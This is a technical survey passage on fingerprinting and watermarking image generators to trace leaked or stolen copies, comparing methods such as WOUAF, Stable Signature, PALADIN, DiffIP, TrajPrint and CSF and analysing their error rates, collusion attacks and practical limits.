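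A family match alone doesn't prove an owner's claim. The distance between two fingerprints is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. It also can't show that one model was copied from the other, since SD3.5-medium and SD3.5-large match as siblings. Many descendants are also legal, because the base model's licence allows fine-tuning.

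## Writing a user identifier into a generator's weights

Identical copies of a generator leave identical accidental traces, so those traces can't distinguish one customer's copy from another's. An owner who licenses a generator to a thousand customers and later finds its pictures on an unlicensed website may know that a copy leaked, but not which one. To find out, the owner can embed a different identifier in each copy and keep the bit reader, the network that recovers the identifier's bits from the copy's pictures.

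An identifier in the generator's weights leaves no separate stamping step for a customer to delete. Stamping the string on each picture after generation is simpler and works while the owner runs the generator, but a customer who has the files can switch the stamp off. The open-source release of Stable Diffusion stamped its pictures this way, and Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that a user could disable the stamp by commenting out one line of code.

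### Marking the training images

In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together, one to hide 100 bits in a photograph with changes too faint to notice and one to read the bits back. They then hid the same string in every training image and trained an ordinary GAN on the marked images, without changing its code. The GAN learned the hidden pattern along with the faces and bedrooms in the images, and the second network could recover the string from pictures the GAN generated.

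Bit accuracy was 98% or 99% for every combination of GAN and dataset except one, where it was 93%. The effect on image quality was small, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard metric that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The largest rise in FID was from 45.2 to 49.0, and in one case it fell slightly.

Not every hidden mark carries over from the training images to the generated ones. When Yu and colleagues hid the string with two older tools that alter a JPEG file's compression data, the bit reader got 51% and 53% of the bits right, about the same as guessing. They blame the mismatch between hand-crafted marks and the patterns that deep networks learn. When they instead left the training images clean and penalised the GAN directly for wrong bits, bit accuracy reached 93% but the FID rose from 14 to 60.

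Marking the data scales poorly because each customer needs a separate marked dataset and a separate GAN, which takes three to five days to train. This is tolerable for a handful of licensees but infeasible for a model that many people download.

### One training run, many copies

Much the same team solved this problem in *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues, 2020) by training a single GAN on constantly changing strings. A small network turns the string into a vector. For each layer of the generator, a further step turns the vector into one number per channel, where a channel is one of the parallel feature maps that make up the layer's output. The method then multiplies the layer's weights by these numbers, which is called weight modulation. After training, the owner can pick a string for a new customer, do the multiplication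 once and ship the resulting weights in about five seconds.

During training, the pictures had to look real and the bit reader had to recover the string. The reader also had to recover the random numbers that each picture started from, which keeps the pictures varied. The same starting numbers had to give nearly the same picture whatever the string, so that the identifier doesn't affect what the picture shows. With 128-bit strings, bit accuracy was 99.1% to 99.6% on three datasets, and the FID rose by 1.3 to 2.9.

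Changing the strings during training was essential. When Yu and colleagues used only 10 strings, the bit reader got every bit right on those strings but only 51% right on new ones. Accuracy on new strings rose to 75% with 1,000 training strings and 99% with 10,000. A reader trained on too few strings apparently memorises them, whereas one trained on many can read strings that weren't used in training, so the owner can keep assigning new ones.

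Embedding an identifier also avoids the closed-set problem of classifiers that rely on traces generators leave unintentionally. In a test with ten GANs missing from its training data, the 2018 classifier of Yu, Davis and Fritz was right about 10% of the time, while looking up the embedded string gave the correct answer every time.

### WOUAF: scaling the latent decoder

Both GAN methods train the generator from scratch, which is unattractive for a large text-to-image model. Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *WOUAF*, adapted weight modulation to a finished Stable Diffusion model. They have in mind a distributor, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that makes a fresh copy for every download and registers who received it. A new copy takes five steps:

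1. The distributor draws a string φ of 32 random bits.
2. A mapping network M, with two fully connected layers, turns the string into a vector M(φ) of 128 numbers.
3. For each layer l of the latent decoder, a small extra layer $A_l$ turns that vector into a list of scales u, one for each channel.
4. The distributor multiplies every weight that belongs to channel j by the scale $u_j$:

$$W^{\phi}_{i,j,k} = u_j \cdot W_{i,j,k}, \qquad u = A_l(M(\phi)).$$

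5. The customer downloads the scaled weights. The mapping network and the bit reader stay with the distributor.

Each scale applies to every input channel i and filter position k. Suppose a layer has two output channels with the weights (2, 4) and (1, 3). If one customer's string produces the scales 1.1 and 0.9, that customer's weights are (2.2, 4.4) and (0.9, 2.7). Another customer's string might produce 0.95 and 1.05, which gives (1.9, 3.8) and (1.05, 3.15). To either customer, the decoder's weights look ordinary.

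The scales are useful only if they leave a readable mark, so Kim and colleagues trained the mapping network, the extra layers, the latent decoder and the bit reader together. Each training step takes a photograph x, compresses it into a latent z with the model's own encoder, draws a random string, scales the decoder accordingly and rebuilds the photograph. The bit reader, a standard image network called ResNet-50, then estimates the probability $p_i$ that bit i is 1. Training minimises

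$$-\sum_{i=1}^{32}\bigl[\phi_i \log p_i + (1-\phi_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \ell\bigl(x, D_\phi(z)\bigr),$$

where $D_\phi(z)$ is the rebuilt photograph and ℓ measures how different it looks from the original. The sum is large when the reader is confidently wrong about a bit, and ℓ is large when the mark is visible. The diffusion network plays no part in any of this. Training therefore needs no text prompts, and a version trained only on ImageNet photographs worked as well as the main one.

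Kim and colleagues modulate only the latent decoder because modulating the diffusion network as well gave either good bit accuracy or good images, but not both. The best bit accuracy with both networks modulated was 89%, with an FID of 63.5, compared with 24.4 for the decoder-only version. They don't fully explain why. Part of the reason may be that the diffusion network runs 20 times per image in their set-up, so small disturbances can build up, while the decoder runs once, at the end, so no later step can remove the mark.

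AquaLoRA, a later method, does mark the diffusion network, and it reached about 95% bit accuracy in tests by Fei and colleagues.

The decoder-only version recovered 99% of the bits, and its FID was 24.42 against 24.48 for the unmodified model. Changing the sampler, the number of denoising steps or the strength of the prompt left the bit accuracy at 99%. Accuracy stayed at 99% for strings of up to 64 bits and fell to 97% at 128.

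### Stable Signature: fine-tuning the decoder for each customer

Fernandez and colleagues, whose work came shortly before WOUAF, mark the same component in another way. They first train a bit reader together with a network that hides strings in photographs, then throw the hiding network away. For each customer, they fix a 48-bit string m and fine-tune the latent decoder until the reader finds m in everything it produces. The quantity to minimise is

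$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ penalises wrong bits, $\mathcal{L}_i$ penalises visible differences from the original decoder's output, and λ (2 by default) sets the balance. This takes 100 training steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor. The decoder learns to put the mark in textured areas, where people don't notice it, and to leave plain backgrounds alone.

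A minute per copy adds up to about 69 days of processor time for 100,000 customers. WOUAF takes under a second per copy, so the same number would take less than 28 hours after its one training run.

Fei and colleagues compared both methods with their own, which inserts a small module into the latent decoder and sets the module's parameters from the customer's string. They tested every method with 48 bits on Stable Diffusion 2, using captions from COCO, a standard photograph collection. The unmarked model's FID was 23.26.

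| Method | Marked component | Work for each new copy | Bit accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | Latent decoder | Fine-tuning | 99.5% | 24.06 |
| WOUAF | Latent decoder | One multiplication of the weights | 99.0% | 23.93 |
| Fei and colleagues | Module added to the latent decoder | Setting the module's parameters | 99.6% | 24.03 |
| AquaLoRA | Diffusion network | No retraining | 95.4% | 24.92 |

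The quality differences between the three decoder methods are too small to matter, and the methods' ranking changes on another set of captions. Compute per copy and robustness to attack are better grounds for choosing between them.

### How many bits have to match

Bit accuracy doesn't measure how often the owner names the right customer. If a decoder gets each bit right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 28% of 32-bit strings contain at least one error. Editing the image adds more errors. Fernandez and colleagues measured 88% bit accuracy after strong JPEG compression. The verifier therefore has to accept imperfect matches, and each additional wrong bit it allows makes an innocent customer more likely to match.

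Suppose the identifiers have 32 bits and the verifier accepts a match in at least 28 places. The number of strings that differ from a given identifier in four places or fewer is

$$1 + 32 + 496 + 4{,}960 + 35{,}960 = 41{,}449.$$

If the bits read from an unrelated picture are as random as coin flips, the chance that they match that identifier is 41,449/2³², or about one in 104,000. A match is good evidence if the owner already suspected that customer for other reasons. But if the owner compares the picture with a list of 100,000 customers, the owner should expect about one innocent match, and the chance of at least one is 62%.

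The table shows the effect of other thresholds with the same 100,000 customers. The last column gives the share of genuine pictures that still match their own customer when the reader gets each bit wrong 10% of the time.

| Places that must match, out of 32 | Expected innocent matches among 100,000 | Genuine pictures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00002 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 28 | 0.97 | 79% |
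| 26 | 27 | 96% |

No row in the table shows satisfactory results for damaged images. Kim and colleagues say that 32 bits can serve more than 4 billion users, since there are about that many 32-bit strings, but this holds only if the fingerprint reader never makes a mistake.

Fernandez and colleagues raise the matching threshold as the number of customers, N, grows, which keeps the chance of matching an unrelated picture to any customer at or below one in a million. If such a picture matches one given customer with probability p, it matches at least one of N customers with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is close to Np when Np is small. With 48 bits, the test requires 41 matching bits for a single customer and 44 for a list of 1,000. By the same formula, a list of 100,000 requires 46. They made 1,000 copies, generated 100 pictures with each, and padded the list with unused strings to simulate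 more customers. With 100,000 on the list, the test named the right customer for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. It never named a wrong customer. Missing one picture is less serious because a leaker usually posts several. Three edited pictures give the owner about an 80% chance of naming the customer, if the misses are independent.

The calculation depends on unrelated pictures giving random bits, which an ordinary bit reader doesn't guarantee. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their reader extracted from unmarked pictures were heavily biased and correlated with one another, so they added a correction step to remove both problems.

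Kim and colleagues tested for false matches by running WOUAF's reader on 5,000 pictures without identifiers, including photographs and the output of several generators, and comparing the results with a list of 1 million identifiers. None matched at a threshold of about 30 bits out of 32. If the reader had returned random bits, about 580 of the pictures would have matched an identifier on the list, and about 38 would have matched even at a threshold of 31. The reader probably returns much the same string for most unmarked pictures. If so, most customers are safer from false matches than the formula suggests, but a customer whose identifier resembled that string would match many unrelated pictures. An owner could avoid this by running the reader on many unmarked pictures and never assigning the strings that come up.

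Longer strings also help, even when they are read less accurately. WOUAF read 128-bit strings with 97% accuracy, or about four wrong bits on average. A verifier could tolerate 13 wrong bits, and the chance of a random string matching a given customer would still be below one in a billion billion. For identifying customers, 128 bits at 97% accuracy are therefore far better than 32 bits at 99%.

### PALADIN: spacing the identifiers out

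With random strings, two customers may receive similar identifiers. *PALADIN* (Murthy and Tripathi, 2025) prevents this by adding an error-correcting code to WOUAF. The code lengthens a message of up to 39 bits, enough for a 32-bit identifier, to 63 bits, so that any two valid strings differ in at least nine places. A string with up to four errors is then still closest to the correct one, and the code can restore it. If a string isn't within four errors of any valid one, the code reports it as corrupted, whereas WOUAF's reader always returns some string.

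The code also makes accidental matches very rare. If 100,000 customers have 63-bit strings and the verifier tolerates four errors, the chance that a random string matches any of them is about seven in a billion, compared with 62% in the 32-bit example.

Murthy and Tripathi measure the share of pictures whose recovered identifier contains any error. It was 7% for WOUAF, 0.2% for PALADIN before error correction and 0.04% after it. Most of the improvement therefore came from a newer network as the bit reader and a training objective with more terms for image quality, rather than from error correction. The measure also penalizes WOUAF for many errors that a verifier would tolerate if it required only 30 of 32 bits to match.

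The PALADIN paper argues that 99.9% accuracy makes a method unusable because it leaves a million mistakes among a billion users, and it presents PALADIN as 100% accurate. That figure is the bit accuracy after rounding. By the same arithmetic, PALADIN's error share of 0.04% leaves 400,000 mistakes. The share rose to about 1% under JPEG compression, cropping or some sampler settings. Some of these errors are presumably strings that the code flagged as corrupted, which would not lead to the wrong user being accused.

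PALADIN's images were closer than WOUAF's to those of the unmodified model (FID 6.2 versus 7.7), but farther from the original photographs (14.6 versus 13.6). The unmodified model's FID relative to the photographs was 9.5.

### Customers who combine their copies

Two customers can attack the identifiers without any expertise by averaging the weights of their copies. Fernandez and colleagues tried this on Stable Signature and found that where the two identifiers have the same bit, the merged model's pictures still carry it, and where they differ, the extracted bit is random. If Alice's identifier is 10110010 and Bob's is 10010101, the merged copy gives 10?10???. Two long random identifiers agree on about half their bits, and the random bits match each customer's about half the time, so the merged copy should match each customer's identifier in about 75% of places.

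Fei and colleagues found the same in other methods, with larger groups doing more damage. These are the average shares of bits that matched each colluder:

| Copies averaged | Stable Signature | WOUAF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% |
| 3 | 72% | 74% |
| 5 | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | 62% | 61% |
| 20 | 56% | 58% |

The pictures don't suffer. The FID after merging two copies was 23.8 for Stable Signature and 23.7 for WOUAF, about the same as before.

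A 75% match is too weak to accuse anyone. For a 48-bit string, that is 36 matching bits, and among 100,000 customers about 36 innocent ones would match a random string at least that well. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Fei and colleagues set it so that an innocent customer would match once in 10,000 tries, and the merged copies still matched a given colluder only 41% to 53% of the time. With 100,000 customers, that threshold would also match about ten innocent people per picture.

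They respond by making merged copies useless. The module they add to the latent decoder consists of a convolution, a step that scales and shifts each channel according to the identifier, and another convolution. Before shipping a copy, they use a secret key for each customer to reorder the channels, rescale them and flip some signs, so that the changes cancel out within the copy. For example, if a network computes a · b · x, one customer could receives a = 2 and b = 3 and another a = −6 and b = −1. Both copies compute 6x, but averaging them gives a = −2 and b = 1, which computes −2x.

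The same thing happens on a larger scale. Averaging two of the copies raised the FID from about 24 to 79.5, and even a mixture of 90% of one copy and 10% of the other visibly ruined the images. Cruder ways of merging them, such as taking each weight at random from one copy or the other, also failed.

To defeat this, colluders would have to line up the two copies before averaging them. Fei and colleagues calculate that finding the right order and signs for 128 channels by trial and error would take an impossible number of guesses. But colluders may not have to guess, because the method, as described, gives all copies the same two convolutions before the key scrambles them. Each filter in one copy should therefore be a multiple of exactly one filter in the other. Comparing every filter in one copy with every filter in the other takes 128 × 128 comparisons and would reveal the order, scales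 and signs. Fei and colleagues did not test this attack, so the protection against colluders who know the method is unproven.

Under this scheme, the owner also can't tell who colluded, because the merged copy matches each colluder's identifier in only about 75% of places. Fernandez and colleagues suggest traitor-tracing codes, which choose the identifiers so that any small group shares enough bits to reveal its members. Fei and colleagues object that current methods may not have room for such long codes, and that tracing can only begin once a merged copy exists. *BlackCATT* (2026) applies tracing to federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model together and each holds a copy. Its experiments confirm that embedding different marks in the copies isn't enough to withstand collusion.

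An owner may be able to identify a pair of colluders more easily. The finding of Fernandez and colleagues suggests that the bits on which their identifiers differ vary from picture to picture. If so, an owner with many pictures from the merged copy could see which positions change and which stay fixed. With 48 bits, that pattern would almost certainly fit only one pair among 100,000 customers. This is an inference from how averaging behaves, and identification would be harder with larger groups and with edited pictures.

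### What the owner has to control

An embedded identifier only identifies a copy, so the owner needs reliable records of who received it. A distributor that lets anyone register with an email address can trace a copy only to that address. One person with two accounts can also carry out a collusion attack without a partner. If a thief takes the files from a customer's server, the identifier in the stolen copy is still the customer's.

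The marked component must also stay in use. *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* (2024) objects that decoder-only marks work only for latent diffusion models, and that a user can attack them by retraining the decoder on clean images. Replacing the decoder is even easier if a compatible unmarked one is available, and latent decoders are often interchangeable. Fei and colleagues could use one marked decoder in three systems because all three share an autoencoder. Fernandez and colleagues built Stable Signature on an autoencoder that open-source models also use, so a customer could replace the marked decoder with the public one and remove the identifier without any loss of quality.

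When Fei and colleagues deleted their module from a marked decoder, the FID rose to 185, but this shows only that the marked decoder can't work without the module. A customer who can download a complete unmarked decoder can use that instead of repairing the marked one. These methods therefore suit an owner who has never released the unmarked decoder, and do little for Stable Diffusion, whose unmarked decoder is public.

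The bit reader has to stay secret as well. According to Fernandez and colleagues, someone who obtains it can alter a picture slightly so that the reader no longer finds the identifier, or add another customer's identifier to a picture that customer never made. Kim and colleagues tested a weaker threat, an insider who knows the full training recipe and data but trains a separate version from a different random seed. The original reader recovered only about 50% of the bits from that version's pictures, so knowing the recipe and data wasn't enough to forge an identifier.

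None of these methods helps an owner whose unmarked model is already in circulation, because the owner can't recall the copies.

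## Identifying a diffusion model without changing it

If an unmarked model is already public, its owner has to look for evidence of copying in the model's existing behaviour. *DiffIP* (Li, Qu et al., 2025) describes a common case in which a company publishes the weights of a diffusion model, such as FLUX.1-dev, under a licence that forbids commercial use, and someone fine-tunes a copy and sells the images it generates.

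Li and colleagues found that two marking methods made images only slightly worse: FID was 24.26 for unmarked Stable Diffusion 1.5, 24.77 with Stable Signature and 24.88 with AquaLoRA. Image quality, another common argument for intrinsic fingerprints, is therefore a weak one, and the main case for them is models that are already public.

Independent diffusion models can be hard to tell apart. According to *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses*, models trained on separate parts of a dataset can end up with nearly identical denoising networks. In *Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Teng, Quan and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem. They started with a picture of a horse and worked backwards to the noise from which one model would generate it. Most of the other models also generated the horse from that noise.

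Closely related diffusion models still differ in how they remove noise. The spectral coupling experiment compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which share nearly all their weights. Simple classifiers given only the pixels or frequencies of the images did little better than guessing. The experiment then added noise confined to one frequency band and measured how the network's errors spread across all the bands. A classifier using 192 of these measurements identified the right model 98.5% of the time. An ownership test should match a model to its close relatives, so this distinction is too fine for that purpose. The measurements also require the model's files.

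### DiffIP: comparing the denoising steps

*DiffIP* (Li et al., 2025) also requires the model files. It assumes that both sides hand their models to a third party, who runs both on the same 200 prompts, with 20 random seeds per prompt, and records the features after every denoising step. According to the paper's supplement, the third party then compresses the features to 20 numbers per step, so the two models can have different architectures.

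Fine-tuning shifts the features so much that a direct comparison gives derived models a similarity below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore look for a simple transformation that undoes the shift. It may rotate or reflect the suspect's features (Q), scale each coordinate separately (S) and move them all by a constant (h). For one step of each model, the distance is

$$\min_{Q,S,h}\ \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert QSx_i - h - y_j\rVert^2,$$

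where $x_i$ holds the suspect's features for seed i and $y_j$ holds the target's for seed j. The verifier computes the best Q for a fixed S, then the best S for that Q, and repeats until the distance stops falling.

This formula can't work as published, because it compares every suspect result with every target result, even when their seeds differ. Suppose the features are single numbers, and for two seeds the suspect gives 1 and −1 and the target gives 2 and −2. If the verifier pairs them by seed, a scale of 2 makes them match exactly. If it uses all four pairs, the best scale is 0 and the distance is 4, whatever numbers the suspect gives. The published scores vary widely between suspects, so the experiments presumably paired the results by seed.

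A fine-tuned copy may also denoise at a different pace or in a different number of steps. The verifier therefore finds the cheapest way to match the two sequences of steps without changing their order. If D(s, t) is the distance between step s of the suspect and step t of the target, the lowest total up to that point is

$$C(s,t) = D(s,t) + \min\{C(s-1,t),\ C(s,t-1),\ C(s-1,t-1)\}.$$

The verifier converts the final total into a similarity between 0 and 1 and averages it over the prompts. These are the results for two targets:

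| Target | Four fine-tuned copies | Pruned copy | Four unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.02–0.10 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.88–0.99 | 0.84 | 0.04–0.10 |

The gap is wide, but it depends on limiting the transformation. When Li and colleagues allowed any linear transformation, the similarity between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an unrelated model rose from 0.10 to 0.77. None of the unrelated models had the target's architecture, so the experiments don't show how DiffIP would perform on a competitor's model with the same architecture and training data.

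Li and colleagues also compared DiffIP with embedded identifiers after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights. After 1,000 steps, DiffIP still identified the model 92.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% for Stable Signature and 0% for AquaLoRA. The Stable Signature result is surprising because its mark is in the latent decoder, and LoRA normally changes only the diffusion network. Chen and colleagues also list Stable Signature as surviving LoRA on three models. Li and colleagues say they set the threshold by experiment for a false positive rate of one in a million. Checking a rate that low would take millions of comparisons with independent models, and they don't say how many they made.

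### TrajPrint: a starting noise that only the target can read

A verifier who can choose the noise doesn't need to see the model's features. Teng and colleagues compute noise for every denoising step so that the target model generates a QR code. In their tests on seven models, only the model the noise was computed for produced a code that a phone could scan. They acknowledge that the method is inconvenient to use on a closed online service.

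TrajPrint, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs only the starting noise. It relies on deterministic sampling, which the owner can run backwards from an image to its noise:

1. The owner hides a 48-bit message in an ordinary photograph, using an existing pair of networks that write and read such messages.
2. The owner runs the target's denoising backwards from the photograph to a starting noise $x_T$. This is only approximate, and the errors destroy the message.
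3. The owner repairs the noise z by gradient descent, starting from $x_T$, so as to minimise

$$L_w(z) + 0.6\,L_{rec}(z) + 0.05\,\lVert z - x_T\rVert^2.$$

Here $L_w$ penalises wrong bits, $L_{rec}$ penalises visible differences from the photograph, and the last term keeps z close to $x_T$. The message is in the test image and the target model's weights never change, so this is still an intrinsic fingerprint.

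The verifier gives z to the suspect and reads the bits from the image that comes out. Chen and colleagues repeat this with 20 photographs and use a t-test to check whether the average bit accuracy $\bar a$ is above the 50% expected from guessing:

$$t = \frac{\bar a - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where s is the standard deviation over the n photographs. They call the suspect stolen if the p-value, the chance of so high an average from guessing alone, is below 0.001.

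Chen and colleagues tested five models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, DeciDiffusion and PixArt-α. Each model recovered 98% to nearly 100% of the bits from its own noise, and 53% to 59% from noise made for another model. When they started the search from random noise instead of $x_T$, the other models recovered 66% to 77%, and the test would have falsely flagged all of them. Fine-tuned copies of the three Stable Diffusion models recovered 92% to 96%, even after 5,000 steps of LoRA training.

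The t-test assumes that an innocent model recovers 50% of the bits, but all 20 mismatched pairs averaged more than that. The t-value grows with the number of photographs, so testing more of them makes a false accusation more likely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 recovered 59.4% of the bits from noise made for version 1.5, with a p-value of 0.032. If the average and spread stayed the same over 100 photographs, the p-value would be below 0.0001, and the test would classify version 2.1 as stolen. A verifier could avoid this by testing against the accuracy of known independent models, which was about 55%.

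TrajPrint also needs the suspect to use a deterministic sampler. Bit accuracy held up with two such samplers and with 20 to 100 denoising steps, but it dropped with a sampler that adds fresh noise along the way. Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because the verifier doesn't look inside the suspect, though they concede that the suspect has to accept custom starting noise. ComfyUI and Stable Diffusion WebUI accept it, but people usually run those programs themselves. A service that accepts only a seed isn't enough, because a 512-pixel image from Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random numbers, and a seed can only select a set of numbers that the service's random number generator can produce.

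### Collapsed generation: the same picture from every seed

Huang and colleagues use a different oddity. A diffusion model normally draws a different picture for each seed, but for a few prompts it draws nearly the same one every time. This often happens when the model has memorised a training image along with its caption. One such prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1 reads "Pencil pleat curtain in collection Linen, fabric: 392-05". To measure this, they generate K pictures from a prompt and average the similarity s of every pair, using a network built to detect copied images:

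$$\bar s = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j).$$

If the suspect model runs behind a service, the fingerprint must consist of ordinary text prompts. The owner can find candidates by recording the loss on each training image, because captions that cause collapse are far more common among images with an unusually low loss. The owner then generates four pictures from each candidate and keeps the four prompts whose pictures are most alike. Huang and colleagues had no training records for the models they tested, so they chose from 500 published prompts per model that were known to make that model reproduce training images.

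If the verifier has the suspect's files, the owner can create the collapse instead of looking for it. A diffusion model doesn't read text directly. A text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of vectors, and the owner can adjust these numbers by gradient descent. Comparing finished pictures would be slow, but a collapsed picture takes shape within the first few steps. The search therefore runs only the first five or ten steps from K different noises and minimises the spread of the results,

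$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert x^{(k)}(c) - \bar x(c)\rVert^2,$$

where $x^{(k)}(c)$ is the partly denoised latent from noise k with the embedding c, and $\bar x(c)$ is the average over all K. This takes about 25 seconds per embedding.

In both cases the verifier needs 16 pictures, four from each of four prompts or embeddings. The verifier averages the four similarity scores into $\bar s_f$ and compares it with the scores of 50 ordinary prompts on the target, which have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$:

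$$t = \frac{\bar s_f - \mu_0}{\sigma_0\sqrt{1 + 1/50}}.$$

A p-value below 0.0001 counts as a match. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the target, these were the p-values for three related models:

| Suspect | Text prompts | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Deliberate v4 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Realistic Vision 2.0 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Strictly, version 1.5 isn't a copy of 1.4, because both continue the training of version 1.2. The fingerprint recognises shared ancestry.

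The results for unrelated models are also good, but there are few of them. The text prompts distinguished Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2.1, and the embeddings distinguished Stable Diffusion 1.4 from DeciDiffusion. The embeddings also worked on PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3, but each of these uses its own embedding format, so the verifier can't submit a fingerprint made for either one to any of the other models. For large models, the evidence that the method avoids false accusations therefore comes from two pairs.

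Huang and colleagues ran a smaller but more informative experiment, which tested the hard case that DiffIP's tests left out. They trained four models on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only the random seed. Each model's fingerprint gave a much lower p-value on that model than on the other three. The setting was artificial, though, because every training image had its own label and the team showed 500 of the images about ten times as often as the rest to encourage collapse.

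A p-value of 10⁻²⁰ measures how unusual the pictures would be for an ordinary prompt on the target, not the chance of a false accusation. An independent model that gives similar pictures for every prompt would also pass the test. Huang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the verifier needn't send ordinary prompts to the suspect, but sending a few would rule out this possibility.

The text version also depends on memorisation, which developers of newer models try to prevent by removing duplicate images from the training data. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained this way, and Huang and colleagues tested only embeddings on it. They argue that unusual images and long training will always leave a few collapsing prompts, and that four are enough, but they haven't shown this for a model trained on deduplicated data. Turning the embeddings back into text didn't work, although the best attempt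 came close to the threshold.

*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses memorisation more directly. The owner keeps some of the training images secret. The verifier adds noise to each of them, has the suspect model estimate the clean image in one step, and counts how many estimates are unusually accurate. If the accuracy threshold is set so that 1% of unseen images pass, about 50 of 5,000 secret images should pass with an unrelated model, and the chance of 100 passing is far below one in a million. The suspect must also differ clearly from public reference models. The method doesn't alter the target model, but it requires access to the suspect's files and training images that the owner has kept secret.

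### CSF: what a model draws when the prompt leaves it open

*CSF* (Compositional Semantic Fingerprinting; Lee, Koo and Kwak, 2026) identifies a diffusion model using only text prompts and the images it generates. It uses vague prompts that combine several conditions, such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal". One model may tend to draw foxes and another wolves. Fine-tuning data often contains animals but almost never this combination, so a fine-tuned copy should keep its base model's preferences.

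The verifier generates 30 pictures with the suspect model for each of 42 prompts. CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text, turns each picture into a list of probabilities over possible answers, such as 70% fox and 20% wolf. The verifier does the same with six base models, measures how far the suspect's 30 lists would have to shift to match each base model's, and records the closest base model as the match for that prompt.

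If a base wins w of n prompts, Lee and colleagues estimate its true winning rate as (w + 1)/(n + 2) and calculate a 95% interval around it. They attribute the suspect to that base only if the whole interval is above one half. A base that wins all 42 prompts has an estimated rate of 43/44, or 0.977.

The test matched all 13 variants of FLUX, Kandinsky and four versions of Stable Diffusion to the right base model. Seven had a perfect score, and some had been distilled or trained on human preferences. The weakest was DreamShaper, a blend of fine-tuned models, which scored 0.659, with 28 wins out of 42 and an interval that starts only slightly above one half. A few prompts, such as baked goods in front of a brick wall, failed because the models didn't draw anything recognisable.

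The experiment included no suspect models from outside the six families. CSF therefore has the same closed-set problem as the image classifiers, and an independent model could be attributed to whichever of the six base models it most resembles. The test supports a claim that a suspect comes from SDXL rather than FLUX, but it gives no false positive rate for models trained from scratch. An owner could estimate this rate by running the test on models known to be unrelated.

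Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VerifyPrompt*, also use only text, but their aim is to check whether a reseller who advertises DALL-E 3 is really running a cheaper model. They search for a prompt that makes one model draw the wrong thing while other models follow it correctly, and report an accuracy above 90%. They treat a fine-tuned copy as a different model, so the method isn't designed to catch theft. When Huang and colleagues tried an earlier version of the method, it mistook Stable Diffusion 2.1 for version 1.4.

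### What an ordinary image service allows

An ordinary image service accepts a text prompt and returns a picture. Some also accept a seed or a number of steps, but they rarely accept starting noise or embeddings, and they don't show the intermediate steps. The operator chooses the sampler. That leaves two of the designs:

| Method | What the verifier submits | What else it needs | Works through an ordinary service |
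|---|---|---|---|
| DiffIP | Prompts and seeds | Features from every step of both models | No |
| TrajPrint | Starting noise | Deterministic sampling and a suspect that accepts noise of the same shape | No |
| Collapsed generation, embeddings | Prompt embeddings | The same embedding format as the target | No |
| Collapsed generation, text | Four prompts, four times each | Prompts the target has memorised, and a new seed each time | Yes |
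| CSF | 42 prompts, 30 times each | A list of candidate base models, and a new seed each time | Yes |

Even these two assume that the service behaves like the bare model. A service that returns a stored picture for a repeated prompt would look collapsed, whichever model it runs. Some services also use a language model to rewrite prompts before passing them to the image model. Huang and colleagues tested such rewriting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the fingerprint still matched, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rewriting is probably a bigger problem for CSF. If the language model turns "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal" into "a fox in a dark alley", the pictures reflect the language model's preference and are weak evidence about the image model.

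At DALL-E 3's price of 4 cents per image, testing a suspect model with CSF costs about $50 for 1,260 images, while collapsed generation costs 64 cents for 16 images and is much less likely to attract attention.

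## The case for keeping decision-boundary methods

Some researchers think decision-boundary methods can work for graph networks, GANs and diffusion models, so an owner would not need a separate kind of fingerprint for each. Many graph networks are already classifiers, and an owner can attach a classifier to a generator. Labels are also harder to disguise than embeddings, because a thief who scrambles them gives customers wrong answers.

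### Graph networks as ordinary classifiers

Boundaries also help a verifier who sees class probabilities. Suppose a model computes a score s for label B and converts it to the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For an input (x, y), a stolen copy uses s = x + y − 10.2, and an independent model uses s = 1.2x + 0.8y − 10.

| Input | Copy's score | Independent model's score | Copy's probability of B | Independent model's probability of B |
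|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1.5), near both boundaries | −0.7 | 0.8 | 33% | 69% |
| (15, 0), far from both | 4.8 | 8.0 | 99.2% | 99.97% |

The scores differ twice as much at the distant input, but a verifier who sees only probabilities would hardly notice the difference. Near the boundary, a smaller difference in scores changes the probability a lot.

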